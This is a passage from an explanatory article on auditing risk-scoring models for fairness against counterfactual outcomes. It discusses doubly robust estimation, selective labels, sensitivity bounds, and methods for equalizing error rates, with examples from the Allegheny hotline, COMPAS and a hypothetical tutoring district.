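| Estimated risk (m) | Estimated chance of tutoring (e) | Outcome model alone | Inverse weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 60% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **40%** | 60% | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| **50%** | 50% | 50 | 40 | 50 |
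| **40%** | 50% | 40 | 40 | 48 |

In the last row, each of the simpler methods is 20% too low, while the doubly robust estimate is only 4% too low. The 4% is 20% of 20%, because the errors of the two models multiply. This matters for flexible machine-learning models, whose errors often shrink slowly as records are added. If each model's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, the product of the two errors shrinks with the square root, as fast as ordinary sampling error. Coston and colleagues can therefore calculate standard confidence intervals, as long as the models are fitted on different records from those used for evaluation.

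Doubly robust estimation protects against a mistake in one of the two models, but not against something that influenced the screeners and was never recorded. Its estimates can also be unstable when some weights are very large. If the district had tutored 95 of the 100 pupils, each of the other five would count 20 times, and a chance difference in one pupil's result could change the estimate by 20 pupils.

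In Coston and colleagues' simulation, where they knew every Y0, the doubly robust curves came closest to the true ones. Evaluating against recorded outcomes made the wrong model look like the better predictor of Y0. The simulation favored the doubly robust method because both the outcome model and the treatment model had the correct mathematical form, which an auditor of real records can't be sure of.

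### Two models of the Allegheny hotline

Coston and colleagues then applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline. The outcome they used was re-referral, meaning another call about the same case within six months. They did not use foster care placement, which the county's own model predicts, because placement data contain no information about risk without an investigation.

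They trained two random forests, an "observational" model on the recorded outcomes of all calls and a "counterfactual" model on only the calls that screeners had screened out. The observational model was more accurate and better calibrated when judged against recorded outcomes, and the two seemed about equally good among screened-out calls alone. In the doubly robust evaluation, however, the counterfactual model was more accurate and better calibrated.

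The counterfactual model's calibration by race looked poor against recorded outcomes but good against doubly robust estimates of Y0. By the same estimates, the observational model understated risk for both Black and white children, as expected of a model trained on outcomes that investigations had improved.

However, the doubly robust evaluation uses the counterfactual model as its outcome model, m, so it isn't an independent check on that model. If screeners acted on information missing from the records, the model and the evaluation would tend to err in the same direction. The weighted correction can't remove that error, because it too comes only from screened-out calls.

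Coston and colleagues compared the two models' scores with later decisions by social workers, who choose which investigated families to offer services and which children to place outside the home. If the workers judge risk competently, scores should be highest for placed children and lowest for screened-out calls. The counterfactual model's scores followed that order, but the observational model put more high-risk cases among the screened-out calls than in any other group.

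Screeners were investigating about half of all calls. If each model had selected the same share, the counterfactual model would have caught 73% of the cases in which a child was later placed, and the observational model about 50%, which is about what choosing calls at random would catch. The difference between the models was even larger for families that accepted services.

A related test measured how well the re-referral scores predicted placement among investigated cases. It used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen placed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unplaced one. Random scores would have an AUROC of 0.50. The counterfactual model had an AUROC of 0.62 and the observational model 0.48, with confidence intervals of about 0.01 or 0.02 either way.

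These checks are more convincing than the doubly robust comparison alone because they don't require exchangeability. But they treat social workers' decisions as a guide to risk, and Baron and colleagues' finding of racial disparities in foster care is a reason to be cautious about doing so. They also test only how well the models rank cases. A model could rank cases well in each racial group even if the doubly robust estimates of its error rates are wrong.

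### When decision-makers know more than the records

Suppose the tutoring district's teachers could recognize struggling pupils and gave every tutor to a pupil who would otherwise have failed. The eight counts of flags and outcomes stay the same, but exchangeability fails. Among M's flagged pupils, 224 had no tutor and 104 of those failed, so an auditor would estimate that 204 of the 440 were at risk, when the correct number is 320. Across all of M, the estimate would be 263 at-risk pupils instead of 400. The estimated counterfactual false positive rates would be 32% for M and 23% for L, although both are actually 20%. The estimated true positive rates, 78% for M and 80% for L, would be closer to the correct values.

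More records of the same kind wouldn't help the auditor determine the counterfactual error rates. The auditor can only estimate a range for them without another source of information about what would have happened to treated people if they hadn't been treated.

Much of the work on this problem concerns selective labels, such as loan repayments that a lender sees only when it lends. It applies here too, because once the target is Y0, a treated person is someone whose label is missing. (There is one exception. If tutoring never does harm, a tutored pupil who failed would also have failed without a tutor.)

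One source of information is the random assignment of cases to decision-makers. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studies bail in New York City, where courts assign judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. The bad outcome is pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being rearrested. It can be observed only if the judge releases the defendant, so release is the baseline.

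Some judges are more lenient than others. If defendants are assigned to judges at random, lenient and strict judges get similar defendants on average, including in ways that no record captures. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would therefore estimate the rate for all defendants. No judge does, but some release 85% or more, so the method extends the trend among lenient judges to a release rate of 100%. Suppose that misconduct among released defendants is 27% for judges who release 70%, 29% for those who release 80%, and 31% for those who release 90%. A straight line then gives 33% for all defendants. Arnold and colleagues use the same extrapolation to estimate how misconduct is related to race and to each input of the risk score.

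The method requires random assignment, judges who affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining, and a trend that continues to 100% in the assumed shape. The records don't have to explain the judges' decisions. The method gives a single estimate with a standard error instead of a range. A conventional risk score was 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, with a standard error below one point. Arnold and colleagues then adjusted the inputs to remove this gap and corrected for the missing outcomes. The resulting model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

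The measured racial gap combines the gap among people who would commit misconduct with the gap among people who wouldn't, so it isn't quite a difference in either error rate, and opposite gaps could partly cancel. Correcting for missing outcomes improved accuracy but made little difference to the racial gap, so in this dataset an audit of that gap without the correction might have been roughly right.

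Baron and colleagues used quasi-random assignment to study child protection, but the method would be harder to apply to the hotline. The baseline there is no investigation, and screeners investigate about half of calls. An auditor would therefore have to extrapolate from screeners who leave perhaps half of calls uninvestigated to a hypothetical screener who leaves all of them, which is much further than from 85% to 100%. Screeners might also influence later calls in other ways, such as through the advice they give on the phone.

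### Ranges instead of single numbers

Without that kind of chance variation, an auditor can assume a limit on how badly exchangeability fails and report every error rate consistent with that limit. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies the limit to outcomes. For the hotline, exchangeability means that investigated families, if left alone, would have had the bad outcome exactly as often as uninvestigated families with the same records. An auditor might instead assume that they would have had it between 1 and 1.5 times as often.

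The unseen outcomes affect both the top and the bottom of the fraction that defines a true positive rate. The highest possible rate comes from assuming as many unseen bad outcomes as the limit allows among flagged people and as few as possible among unflagged people. The lowest rate comes from the reverse. Take the first version of the tutoring records, where exchangeability held, and let the factor range from 1 to 1.25:

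| | Counterfactual TPR | Counterfactual FPR |
|---|---|---|
| **Group M** | 79% to 82% | 12% to 20% |
| **Group L** | 80% to 81% | 18% to 20% |

The ranges are wider for M because more of its pupils had tutors. An auditor is therefore less certain about the group that was treated more often in the past, even when both groups are the same size.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third were funded, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. They evaluated a default score, assuming that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones. If unfunded applicants were exactly as likely to default, the score's AUROC was 0.637. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705, or from barely useful to fairly good.

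Comparisons between groups can hold under more uncertainty than that. The score's mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes, and the conclusion that it is larger holds until the factor reaches 1.69. The groups' ROC curves were almost identical to begin with, and at a factor of 1.25 the ranges for their AUROCs nearly coincided. An auditor could therefore be fairly confident that the score has a larger mean squared error for lower-income applicants but unable to say which group has the lower AUROC.

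Choosing the limit requires a judgement about outcomes nobody observed. In the district where teachers tutored only pupils who were about to fail, unflagged tutored pupils in M would, without tutoring, have failed more than nine times as often as unflagged untutored ones, so a range that allowed a factor of at most 1.5 would rest on a false assumption. Rambachan and colleagues describe two ways to get the limit from data. A lender might use a related outcome that it sees for everyone, such as default on a credit card, if that outcome tracks loan default equally well for funded and unfunded applicants. Random assignment of decision-makers also implies limits. This method doesn't require extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone, but it gives a range instead of a single estimate.

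Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, use records from before a treatment existed. Everyone in those records went untreated, so every outcome is a Y0. They estimate the opportunity rate, the share of at-risk people who received the treatment once it became available. This measures the fairness of past treatment, not of a model. (For a model's error rates, the old records could be enough by themselves. An auditor could run the model on them and compare its flags with the outcomes, if the population and its risks had not changed.)

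In one of their examples, 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50. At most ten of those 50 would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 received treatment. The opportunity rate is therefore between 44% and 56%, however the doctors chose whom to treat.

The tutoring district could do the same if it had results from before the tutoring began. In the first version of its records, M tutored 297 of its 440 flagged pupils. The district would know from the old results that about 120 of those 440 were safe, so at least 177 of the tutored pupils must have been at risk. Adding the unflagged pupils gives an opportunity rate between 44% and 94% for M, and between 0% and 39% for L. These ranges are wide but don't overlap, so the district could prove that at-risk pupils in M got tutors more often than those in L, whatever the teachers knew.

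The method works less well when the bad outcome is rare. Byun and colleagues applied it to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for Covid-19, using American patient records. Death was much less common than treatment, so with no limit on hidden reasons the range ran from nobody to everybody. They then added a limit, γ, on how far treatment could depend on Y0 among patients with the same records:

1/γ ≤ P(T = 1 | Y0 = 0, X) / P(T = 1 | Y0 = 1, X) ≤ γ

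Among patients who would have died without treatment, Black patients received Paxlovid less often than white patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less often than Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. Beyond those values, the ranges overlap. For comparison, when Byun and colleagues left diabetes out of the records and measured how much it affected treatment, the corresponding value was 1.09.

They conclude that the disparities are robust to a hidden factor as influential as diabetes. For Black and white patients the margin is small, since 1.11 is only just above 1.09 and several smaller hidden factors could add up to more. The method also assumes that patients' risk of death without the drug, given their records, was the same before and after it arrived. That assumption is open to doubt because Paxlovid became available in the United States in December 2021, just as Omicron was replacing Delta.

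### Records that the model helped to create

The methods so far treat the records as fixed. But once an agency uses a model, the model's flags affect which outcomes appear in the next year's records. Three papers from 2026 study versions of this problem for selective labels.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that equality among accepted people doesn't imply equality overall. Equal opportunity, for example, compares how often each group's good borrowers get loans. Among people who got loans, that share is always 100%, so a lender that checked only its own borrowers would find perfect equality however it made its decisions.

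One method predicts the missing outcomes and bounds the error in those predictions. It assumes that the recorded features explain who was accepted, which is reasonable when an algorithm makes the decision, and that every kind of rejected applicant had some chance of acceptance under earlier policies. The bound tightens with more data and loosens as accepted and rejected applicants become less alike. In simulated lending, the method left a gap of 3 percentage points between the groups' good borrowers. Four methods trained only on accepted applicants left gaps of 30 to 41 points, and one trained on every outcome left a gap of 5. The method achieved this partly by accepting riskier applicants, and its total reward was about 23% below that of the least restrained lender.

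A strict threshold rules out that kind of exploration, because nobody below it has any chance of acceptance. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which everybody would repay, but the first model lends only to the tenth of people who share a certain feature. Retrained on those borrowers alone, the model links the feature to repayment as strongly as its settings allow, whereas a model trained on everyone's outcomes would not use the feature at all. As a result, the other nine tenths never get a loan.

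The paper's remedy replaces the chance assumption with an interval for each rejected person's probability of repaying. The lender then retrains against the worst case within those intervals. The limit on the error in each round is proportional to the average interval width, with people whose outcomes are known counted as zero. If half of applicants have no recorded outcome and each of their intervals is 0.2 wide, the average is 0.1. If nothing is known about their probability of repaying, each interval runs from 0 to 1 and the average is 0.5, so the limit is five times as large. The method guarantees a limit on how far the model can drift but does not estimate its error rates.

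Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an agency could replace its model with one that is at least as accurate for both groups and no less fair. They can sometimes answer this without assuming anything about whose outcomes are missing, by filling in each missing outcome with the current model's prediction. This is the assumption most favourable to the current model, so if an alternative still makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap in how often each group is flagged, it will do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

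That result covers overall mistakes and flagging rates, not equalized odds. Flagging rates don't depend on outcomes, so missing outcomes make only the accuracy uncertain. For other measures of fairness, Liu, Molinari and Velez assume outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, and that everyone had a reasonable chance of having their outcome recorded. This gives them a single set of best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, with confidence limits, instead of a range of possible sets. They have not yet applied either version to real data, so we don't know how wide the range is in practice without these assumptions.

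## Equalizing counterfactual error rates, and the objections

An agency that can estimate its model's error rates against Y0 can also try to equalize them. Mishler and colleagues published a method for this in 2021. Like Hardt and colleagues' correction, it takes a finished model and chooses four probabilities: the chances that flagged and unflagged people in each group end up with a flag. But it uses Y0 instead of Y, both in the penalty for mistakes and in the error rates that have to match.

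### The same flips, judged against Y0

Let w1 be the cost of a false alarm and w2 the cost of a miss. The method picks the four probabilities that minimize

w1 × P(flagged and Y0 = 0) + w2 × P(not flagged and Y0 = 1)

while keeping the gap between the groups' counterfactual false positive rates within one tolerance and the gap between their counterfactual false negative rates within another. Setting both tolerances to zero requires exact equality. Setting only the second to zero, with no limit on the first, gives a counterfactual version of equal opportunity.

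Nobody can count the people with Y0 = 1, so the method estimates their number from the doubly robust values, z. For each combination of group and flag, it sums w1 − (w1 + w2) × z over everyone in it. The sum is the estimated change in total weighted error from flagging all of them instead of none. In the tutoring district, a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, and 320 of the 440 flagged pupils in group M are at risk. Flagging them changes the weighted error by 440 − 4 × 320 = −840, so the method keeps their flags. Flagging the other 560, of whom 80 are at risk, would add 560 − 4 × 80 = 240. Group L has the same numbers. The rule with the lowest weighted error therefore changes no flags, and it already meets the fairness condition. Its total weighted error, judged against Y0, is 720. The correction against recorded outcomes would have raised that to about 980.

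The agency needs detailed records only to set the probabilities, so researchers can collect them once and include features that the agency could not gather for every new case. Equality of counterfactual error rates should also last longer than equality of observed rates. Introducing the model may change who gets treated, but that doesn't change Y0, so it won't by itself undo the equality.

Mishler and colleagues prove bounds on two quantities for a rule fitted to a sample. The first is the difference between its loss and the loss of the best rule that meets the tolerances. The second is its "excess unfairness", the amount by which its true gaps exceed the tolerances. Both quantities shrink towards zero as fast as the errors in the estimated coefficients. At best, they shrink at the rate of ordinary sampling error, so four times as many records would roughly halve them.

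These guarantees describe what happens as records accumulate. An agency with 2,000 records can't use them to work out how unfair its rule might be, so it should estimate the gaps again on fresh records. The guarantees also depend on consistency, positivity and exchangeability. If unrecorded reasons influenced who got treatment, more records will bring the rule closer to the wrong target. Mishler and colleagues note that exchangeability is plausible even with few recorded features if the model's flag largely determines who gets treatment. But following the flag too closely undermines positivity.

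Equalizing counterfactual error rates can make a model less accurate. In one simulation, the most accurate possible model made mistakes in 24% of cases, and its counterfactual error rates differed between groups by 23 and 40 percentage points. Making the rates exactly equal raised the share of mistakes to 34%. Mishler and colleagues don't consider this increase substantial, but it means about 40% more mistakes. A model trained on recorded outcomes may predict Y0 so poorly that equalizing its error rates makes it more accurate.

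### Reoffending scores in Florida

Mishler and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 3,175 were Black and 2,103 white. The treatment was detention before trial, the baseline was release, and the bad outcome was reoffending within two years. They counted scores of 5 to 10 as high risk, gave the two kinds of mistake equal weight, and allowed gaps of up to five percentage points. They set the probabilities on half of the records and estimated these rates on the other half:

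| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate, Black defendants** | 43% | 39% |
| **False positive rate, white defendants** | 24% | 42% |
| **False negative rate, Black defendants** | 30% | 36% |
| **False negative rate, white defendants** | 53% | 41% |
| **All mistakes** | 36% | 39% |

The gaps fell from 19 and 23 points to 3 and 5. These figures come from the rates because the paper's rows for the gaps seem to have been printed in the wrong order. The rule changed 9% of all labels. It gave a low-risk label to 9% of the Black defendants with high scores and a high-risk label to 23% of the white defendants with low scores. Making the rates exactly equal would have changed nearly 20% of labels and raised the share of mistakes to about 40%.

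Most of the change in false positives came from treating white defendants worse. Among people who would not reoffend, the chance of a high-risk label fell by 4 points for Black defendants and rose by 18 points for white ones. The sample is also too small to show that the rule met its five-point target, because the 95% confidence intervals allow for remaining gaps of 10 to 12 points.

Mishler and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about COMPAS from this. Their records contained only sex, age bracket, number of prior crimes and whether the charge was a misdemeanor or a felony. A judge at a bail hearing presumably knows much more, and the researchers would have needed to consult experts to judge whether exchangeability and positivity held. The records also don't show who was released before trial, so the researchers counted anyone who left jail within three days as released,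 a cutoff they call somewhat arbitrary.

### When the cheapest fair rule flags everyone

The method gave a less useful result on the Allegheny County hotline data. Mishler and colleagues trained a model to predict re-referral without an investigation, flagged the riskiest 25% of calls, and allowed error-rate gaps of at most one percentage point. The model was already nearly fair, with estimated gaps of 2 points in the false positive rate and 9 in the false negative rate.

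The corrected rule flagged almost nobody when false alarms were weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as misses, and everybody when misses were weighted more than twice as heavily as false alarms. It stayed close to the original model only between those weights. A hotline might well consider a missed child more than twice as bad as an unnecessary investigation, and the "optimal" fair rule would then be to investigate every call.

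The same thing happens in the tutoring district at more extreme weights. In each group, 320 of the flagged pupils are at risk and 120 are safe, so the flags stop being worthwhile once a false alarm is more than 320/120, or about 2.7, times as bad as a miss. Among the unflagged pupils, 80 are at risk and 480 are safe, so flagging them too becomes worthwhile once a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. A rule that uses only the group and a yes-or-no flag can't pick out the riskiest of the unflagged pupils. A less accurate model's flags are useful over a narrower range of weights.

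This also means the district should keep its original flags. If it had already corrected them against recorded outcomes and kept only the result, group L's flags would contain so much random noise that the counterfactual method could match the groups' error rates only by making group M's flags less accurate too. That would cost about 1,240, more than the 1,200 it would cost to flag everybody.

A limit on the number of flags would rule out that answer and add only one linear constraint to the program. Mishler and colleagues don't include such a limit. For the hotline, they recommend training a new model with fairness built in, since they had no existing model they needed to preserve.

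### Mixing models instead of flipping flags

Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, replace random flips with a weighted mixture of models. The mixture can include the agency's existing model, new models trained on its records, and even a constant. Each person's score is

b1 × (first model's score) + b2 × (second model's score) + …

and the method chooses the weights b to minimize

average of (score − Y0)² + λ1 × (gap in false positive rates)² + λ2 × (gap in false negative rates)²

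These are generalized error rates, which average scores instead of counting flags. The penalties λ1 and λ2 determine how much accuracy the agency gives up for equality. As before, doubly robust estimates replace Y0. The weights have an exact formula, so a computer can try thousands of penalties quickly and the agency can choose from the results. The agency can also limit the gaps and minimize the error, or limit the error and minimize the gaps. The scores aren't random, so two people with the same data get the same score.

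On simulated data, the most accurate mixture had a mean squared error of 0.07 and gaps of 10 and 8 points. Another mixture cut the gaps to 1 and 2 points and had the same mean squared error to two decimal places.

Mishler and Kennedy also used COMPAS data, adding models based on age bracket and number of prior arrests. These were the results before any penalty:

| | Mean squared error | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
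|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS** | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| **Logistic regression** | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| **Most accurate mixture** | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| **Same prediction for everyone** | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They then tried 1,331 combinations of penalties, including a penalty on the difference in average scores. Nearly all the combinations gave lower error and smaller gaps than COMPAS, and some reduced a gap to zero with little loss of accuracy.

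This is less impressive given the last row of the table, where predicting the same risk for everyone removes both gaps and raises the error by only 0.04. A small rise in error can therefore mean losing much of the model's ability to distinguish high-risk people from low-risk people. COMPAS was also at a disadvantage, because its scores are ranks from 1 to 10, and Mishler and Kennedy divided them by ten and treated them as probabilities when measuring error. They too were unsure whether the causal assumptions held. They reached largely the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with recorded outcomes, so the choice between Y and Y0 seems to have mattered little in these data.

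Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal error rates once an agency applies a threshold. In a test using recorded outcomes from census income data, Mishler and Kennedy found a mixture that had no error-rate gaps between groups at a threshold of 0.5, but it was wrong 24% of the time. Predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 would have been wrong about as often, also with no gaps.

### Error rates depend on how risk is spread

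Some researchers think agencies should not equalize error rates at all, whether observed or counterfactual. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ between groups without any unfairness.

Suppose another district knows every pupil's true risk of failing without a tutor, and flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. Each group has 1,000 pupils, of whom 400 are at risk:

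| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged pupils** | 400, each with a 70% risk | 250, each with a 70% risk |
| **Unflagged pupils** | 600, each with a 20% risk | 750, each with a 30% risk |
| **Counterfactual true positive rate** | 280/400 = 70% | 175/400 = 44% |
| **Counterfactual false positive rate** | 120/600 = 20% | 75/600 = 12.5% |

The district estimates every pupil's risk correctly and treats pupils with the same risk alike, yet both error rates differ between the groups. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the least harmful way to equalize the rates by changing which pupils are flagged is to remove the flags from 150 pupils in the first group. Those pupils have a 70% risk of failing, the same as the pupils in the second group who keep their flags.

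The early version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), gives the economic argument for a single threshold. If detaining someone has a fixed cost and preventing a crime has a fixed benefit, a judge should detain people whose risk exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. When preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50% for everyone. Lowering it for one group means detaining people whose detention does more harm than good. This argument already concerns what a defendant would do if released, so switching from Y to Y0 doesn't answer the objection. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think that allowing a tolerance doesn't answer it either, because their criticism applies in spirit to approximate equality.

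But an agency doesn't know anyone's true risk, only the risk among people with similar records, and the spread of those estimates depends on what the records contain. The second group's estimates might be closer together because its pupils changed schools more often and so have less complete records. Better records could then separate the at-risk pupils from the safe ones, and the low true positive rate would be a sign that the district should collect them. Taking flags away from the first group would still not help the second, so this is a better argument for measuring the gap than for closing it with flips.

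The early version also lists cases in which different thresholds might be reasonable. Detention might do more damage in one group than in another, or decision-makers might be averse to risk and less certain about one group. Policymakers might also decide to put some groups first when there isn't enough money to help everyone who would benefit, which is the situation for most allocation models.

Mishler and colleagues argue that counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal counterfactual error rates, can guarantee equal treatment of people with the same Y0. The guarantee holds if screeners rely on the flag and on other information that, among people with the same Y0, is unrelated to both flag and group. For instance, defendants who would commit no crime if released would have the same chance of detention whatever their race. Equal calibration does not guarantee this, and a model can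 satisfy both criteria only in unusual conditions. The assumption about the other information is strong, but if screeners rely mainly on the flag, any remaining disparity can be small.

### Whether every fair policy wastes something

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that when a policy meets counterfactual equalized odds, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone involved would prefer. Their main example is college admissions, where the treatment is a place at the college and the outcome is graduation.

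The theorem assumes a limited number of places. The people judging the policy may disagree about how much extra weight to give one group, but they must agree on who ranks above whom within each group and on whether admitting a given person is worthwhile. The value of admitting people must also vary smoothly, without large clusters of people with exactly the same value. Under these conditions, for almost every distribution of features and outcomes, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that everyone judging the policy would prefer some other policy within the limit on places. The theorem uses the outcome with treatment, but a footnote extends it to the version with Y0.

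With two groups, the reason is roughly that the college has more conditions to meet than thresholds to set. An efficient policy sets one threshold per group and admits the people above it, so the college has only two numbers to choose. But it has to fill its places, equalize the true positive rates and equalize the false positive rates. If the two groups' ROC curves cross, the thresholds at that point equalize both rates, but they would fill the right number of places only by luck, and a slight change in the distribution would break the match. A policy that meets all three conditions will therefore usually have to pass over some applicants for weaker ones from the same group, which everyone agrees is a waste.

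Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated college applicants. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual equalized odds produced fewer graduates and admitted fewer people from the disadvantaged group than another policy available to the college. They also show that a different kind of fairness, based on imagining a change to an applicant's race, might require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

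The theorem covers this criterion, but it shows only that a better policy exists, not how much better it is. It also concerns only exact equality, so a rule that tolerates gaps of up to five points could still allow an efficient policy with gaps of two. The smoothness condition excludes a district that sees only yes-or-no flags, and in the tutoring example, leaving those flags alone was both the fair choice and the cheapest. The theorem is about decisions, so it applies to a flag only to the extent that people act on it.

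The theorem defines the value of a policy as the sum of the values of treating each person. A deeper objection is that people may care about more than this sum. Someone might object to a system in which harmless people of one race are more likely to go to jail than harmless people of another, even if changing the system would mean preventing fewer crimes. The theorem leaves out that preference, so it can't show that such a person is mistaken, only that they would sometimes have to accept worse results for the group they hope to protect.

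Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to state the goals directly, including any preference for diversity, and choose the policy that best achieves them. They acknowledge that this requires estimates of each decision's effects and agreement on how to value the outcomes. An agency that lacks the data to estimate counterfactual error rates will probably struggle to estimate those effects too.

### Need and benefit

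Y0 measures how badly someone would do without help, but not how much help would improve their outcome. Suppose two groups each have 400 at-risk pupils, and tutoring would enable only 200 in each group to pass. A model flags 320 at-risk pupils in each group, along with equal numbers of safe ones. The flagged pupils include all 200 whom tutoring would help in the first group, but only 120 in the second. The counterfactual error rates are equal, but if the district tutors every flagged pupil, 80 more pupils pass in the first group.

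Imai and Jiang's "principal fairness" requires people with the same pair of potential outcomes, Y0 and Y1, to have the same chance of treatment whatever their group. In their invented bail example, the judge detains 80% of "dangerous" defendants (who would offend even if detained), 50% of "preventable" ones (who would offend only if released) and 20% of "safe" ones (who would not offend either way) in each group. These decisions satisfy principal fairness but violate counterfactual equalized odds. Among defendants who would offend if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 (66%) in one group and 160 of 260 (62%) in the other. The rates differ because a larger share of these defendants are dangerous in the first group, and the judge detains dangerous defendants more often.

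Principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds agree when treatment has the same result for everyone. In the original tutoring district, every tutored pupil passes, so Y1 adds no information. More generally, principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if, among people with the same Y0, results under treatment don't depend on group. This condition fails if, for example, a lunchtime tutor helps only boys.

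Principal fairness is harder to check, because nobody's record contains their outcomes both with and without treatment. Imai and Jiang show that if treatment never harms anyone, an auditor can work out how often each type of person gets treatment from the recorded data and the size of each type. Estimating those sizes requires knowing how people would do both with and without treatment, which an experiment would help establish. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes measuring the largest difference between groups in a judge's decisions about each type of defendant, and testing whether giving the judge a risk score reduces that difference.

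Benefit isn't always the right standard, since hotline screeners have to act on danger alone. Even where it is, a criterion that accounts for benefit doesn't ensure that groups end up equally well off. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fairness in who receives treatment from fairness in the results. In data from a government job-training programme, they found that one group was nearly 20% less likely to get an internship than another. Their definitions compare people with the same recorded features rather than the same Y0.

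Bian and colleagues prove that a policy can be fair in both ways only if neither group does better both with and without treatment. Suppose pupils with a certain record pass 50% of the time without a tutor and 70% with one in group M, and 40% and 80% of the time in group L. Tutoring half of the pupils in each group gives both a pass rate of 60%. But if M's pupils did better in both cases, tutoring the same share of each group could not close the gap. When no policy is fair in both ways, they look for policies where reducing one kind of unfairness would increase the other, and choose the most valuable.

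### Coin tosses and separate rules

The flips in the COMPAS example depend on race and chance. A white defendant with a low score has a 23% chance of being flipped to a high-risk label, while a Black defendant with the same score has no chance of this. The label may affect whether someone goes to jail.

The random flips ignore differences in the original scores, so a defendant who scored 1 has the same chance of a high-risk label as one who scored 4. This makes them harder to defend than a lottery for something scarce among people with equal claims, which can be fair. Tolerances reduce the number of flips, and a mixture of models avoids them, so randomness is more an objection to this method than to the goal of equal counterfactual error rates.

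Separate rules for each group are harder to avoid because the flip method needs each person's group whenever it is used. US law gives agencies reasons both to equalize error rates and not to. Mishler and colleagues cite the doctrine of disparate impact, which prohibits practices that unjustifiably harm people who share a protected characteristic, even unintentionally. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the doctrine of disparate treatment counts against explicit group rules. In 2019, Idaho legislators proposed requiring equal error rates for pretrial risk scores, but the bill did not pass. In 2023, the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions in *SFFA v. Harvard*. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention both the bill and the ruling, but neither settles what a school district or a child-welfare hotline may do.

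Using group membership can make predictions more accurate, whereas the flips use it to make one group's predictions less accurate. In Broward County, for example, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. A judge who ignored sex would therefore detain some women who posed less risk than men the judge released.

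FADE partly avoids this problem. It needs group labels to choose the weights, but if none of the models in the mixture uses the label, the final score doesn't either, so two people with the same record would get the same score whatever their group. The weights may still favour features closely related to group membership, such as a pupil's neighbourhood, and could therefore bring back some of the group-based treatment that leaving out the label was meant to prevent.

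## What this means for fairness audits of allocation models

An agency that decides against equalizing error rates still needs to know them, because a large gap between groups can indicate poor records or a model that works poorly for one group. Most of the work of measuring them comes before calculating any rates and needs no advanced statistics.

### Naming the decision and the baseline

The auditor starts by writing down which decision the score informs and the baseline, meaning what happens to a person if nobody acts. These can be hard to identify because one case can pass through several decisions. After a hotline screener opens an investigation, a caseworker decides whether to offer services, and a judge may decide whether to remove the child. The screener's baseline is no investigation, but the judge's is leaving the child at home, perhaps with services already in place.

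Descriptions of the Allegheny tool show how easily the baseline can be left out. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) defines it as the risk that a court will remove the child within two years if the screener opens an investigation. Under the second definition, the baseline is an investigation, so a child who would be in danger without one but safe at home after one should get a low score.

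### Whether the decision could have changed the outcome

Next, the auditor puts the score, the decision and the outcome in order of time.

| When the outcome is settled | Example | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the decision** | Whether someone the police stop is carrying a weapon | The correct outcome for everyone they search |
| **Later, but the decision can't affect it** | Whether a pupil moves away over the summer, when the school is ordering textbooks | The correct outcome for everyone |
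| **Later, and the decision can affect it** | Whether a pupil passes, when the school is assigning tutors | An outcome for everyone, which treatment has changed for some |
| **Only after a particular decision** | Whether an investigation ends in a child's removal | No outcome for calls that nobody investigated |

Ordering textbooks doesn't make anyone move, so Y and Y0 are the same and observed error rates are enough. Coston and colleagues call this a "pure prediction" setting. Observed rates are also enough for the weapon searches, as long as the auditor accounts for the people who weren't searched.

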